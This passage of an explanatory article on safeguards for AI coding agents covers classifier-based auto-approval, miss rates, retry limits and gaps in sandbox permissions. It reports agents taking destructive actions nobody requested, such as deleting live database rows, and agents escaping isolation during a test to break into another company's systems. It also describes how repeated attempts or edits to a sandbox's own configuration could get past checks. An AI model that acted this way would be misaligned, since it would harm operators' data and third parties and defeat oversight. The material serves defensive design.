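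People are more likely to stay careful if they see fewer approval requests. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. If the software asks about every action, only one request in 1,000 involves a dangerous one. At auto mode's published rates, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the safe ones. If a person reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be dangerous, but the person would not see the two dangerous actions that the classifier missed.

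Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, although people may use the two modes for different kinds of work, and another model graded the severity.

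Repeated attempts can also let a dangerous action through. After blocking an action, auto mode tells the agent to find a safer approach, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent kept proposing dangerous alternatives, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, about 43% of such sequences would get an action through before the third block. The real figure is probably lower, because the alternatives would often resemble the action just blocked. The limit on consecutive blocks is still important, because without it a persistent agent would eventually succeed.

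A 17% miss rate may be acceptable for commands that could ruin an afternoon's work on one computer, but it is far too high for a command that could destroy a company's only copy of its records. Most human reviewers also miss too many dangerous commands to be an adequate safeguard in that case. The operator should prevent the agent from running such commands at all, and can then rely on the classifier for the rest.

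### Gaps in fixed boundaries

Fixed boundaries also fail when people build or configure them badly. Railway had a sound rule for delaying deletions but had not applied it to every route. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which was supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test got out and broke into another company's systems.

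Some permissions allow more than they appear to. NVIDIA notes that a list of approved commands gives little protection if it includes installing software packages, because a package can run any code during installation. An agent that can only write files may also be able to change a settings file that another program later runs. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to prevent an agent from editing the configuration of its own sandbox.

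The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that the security of standards for connecting agents to tools depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone". Operators can check for many of these gaps before an agent finds them by using the agent's own credentials to try the forbidden deletion on a disposable copy, then trying to restore the data from a backup. The test has to cover every route the agent could use. At Railway, a test through the dashboard would have passed even though the older route still deleted everything at once.
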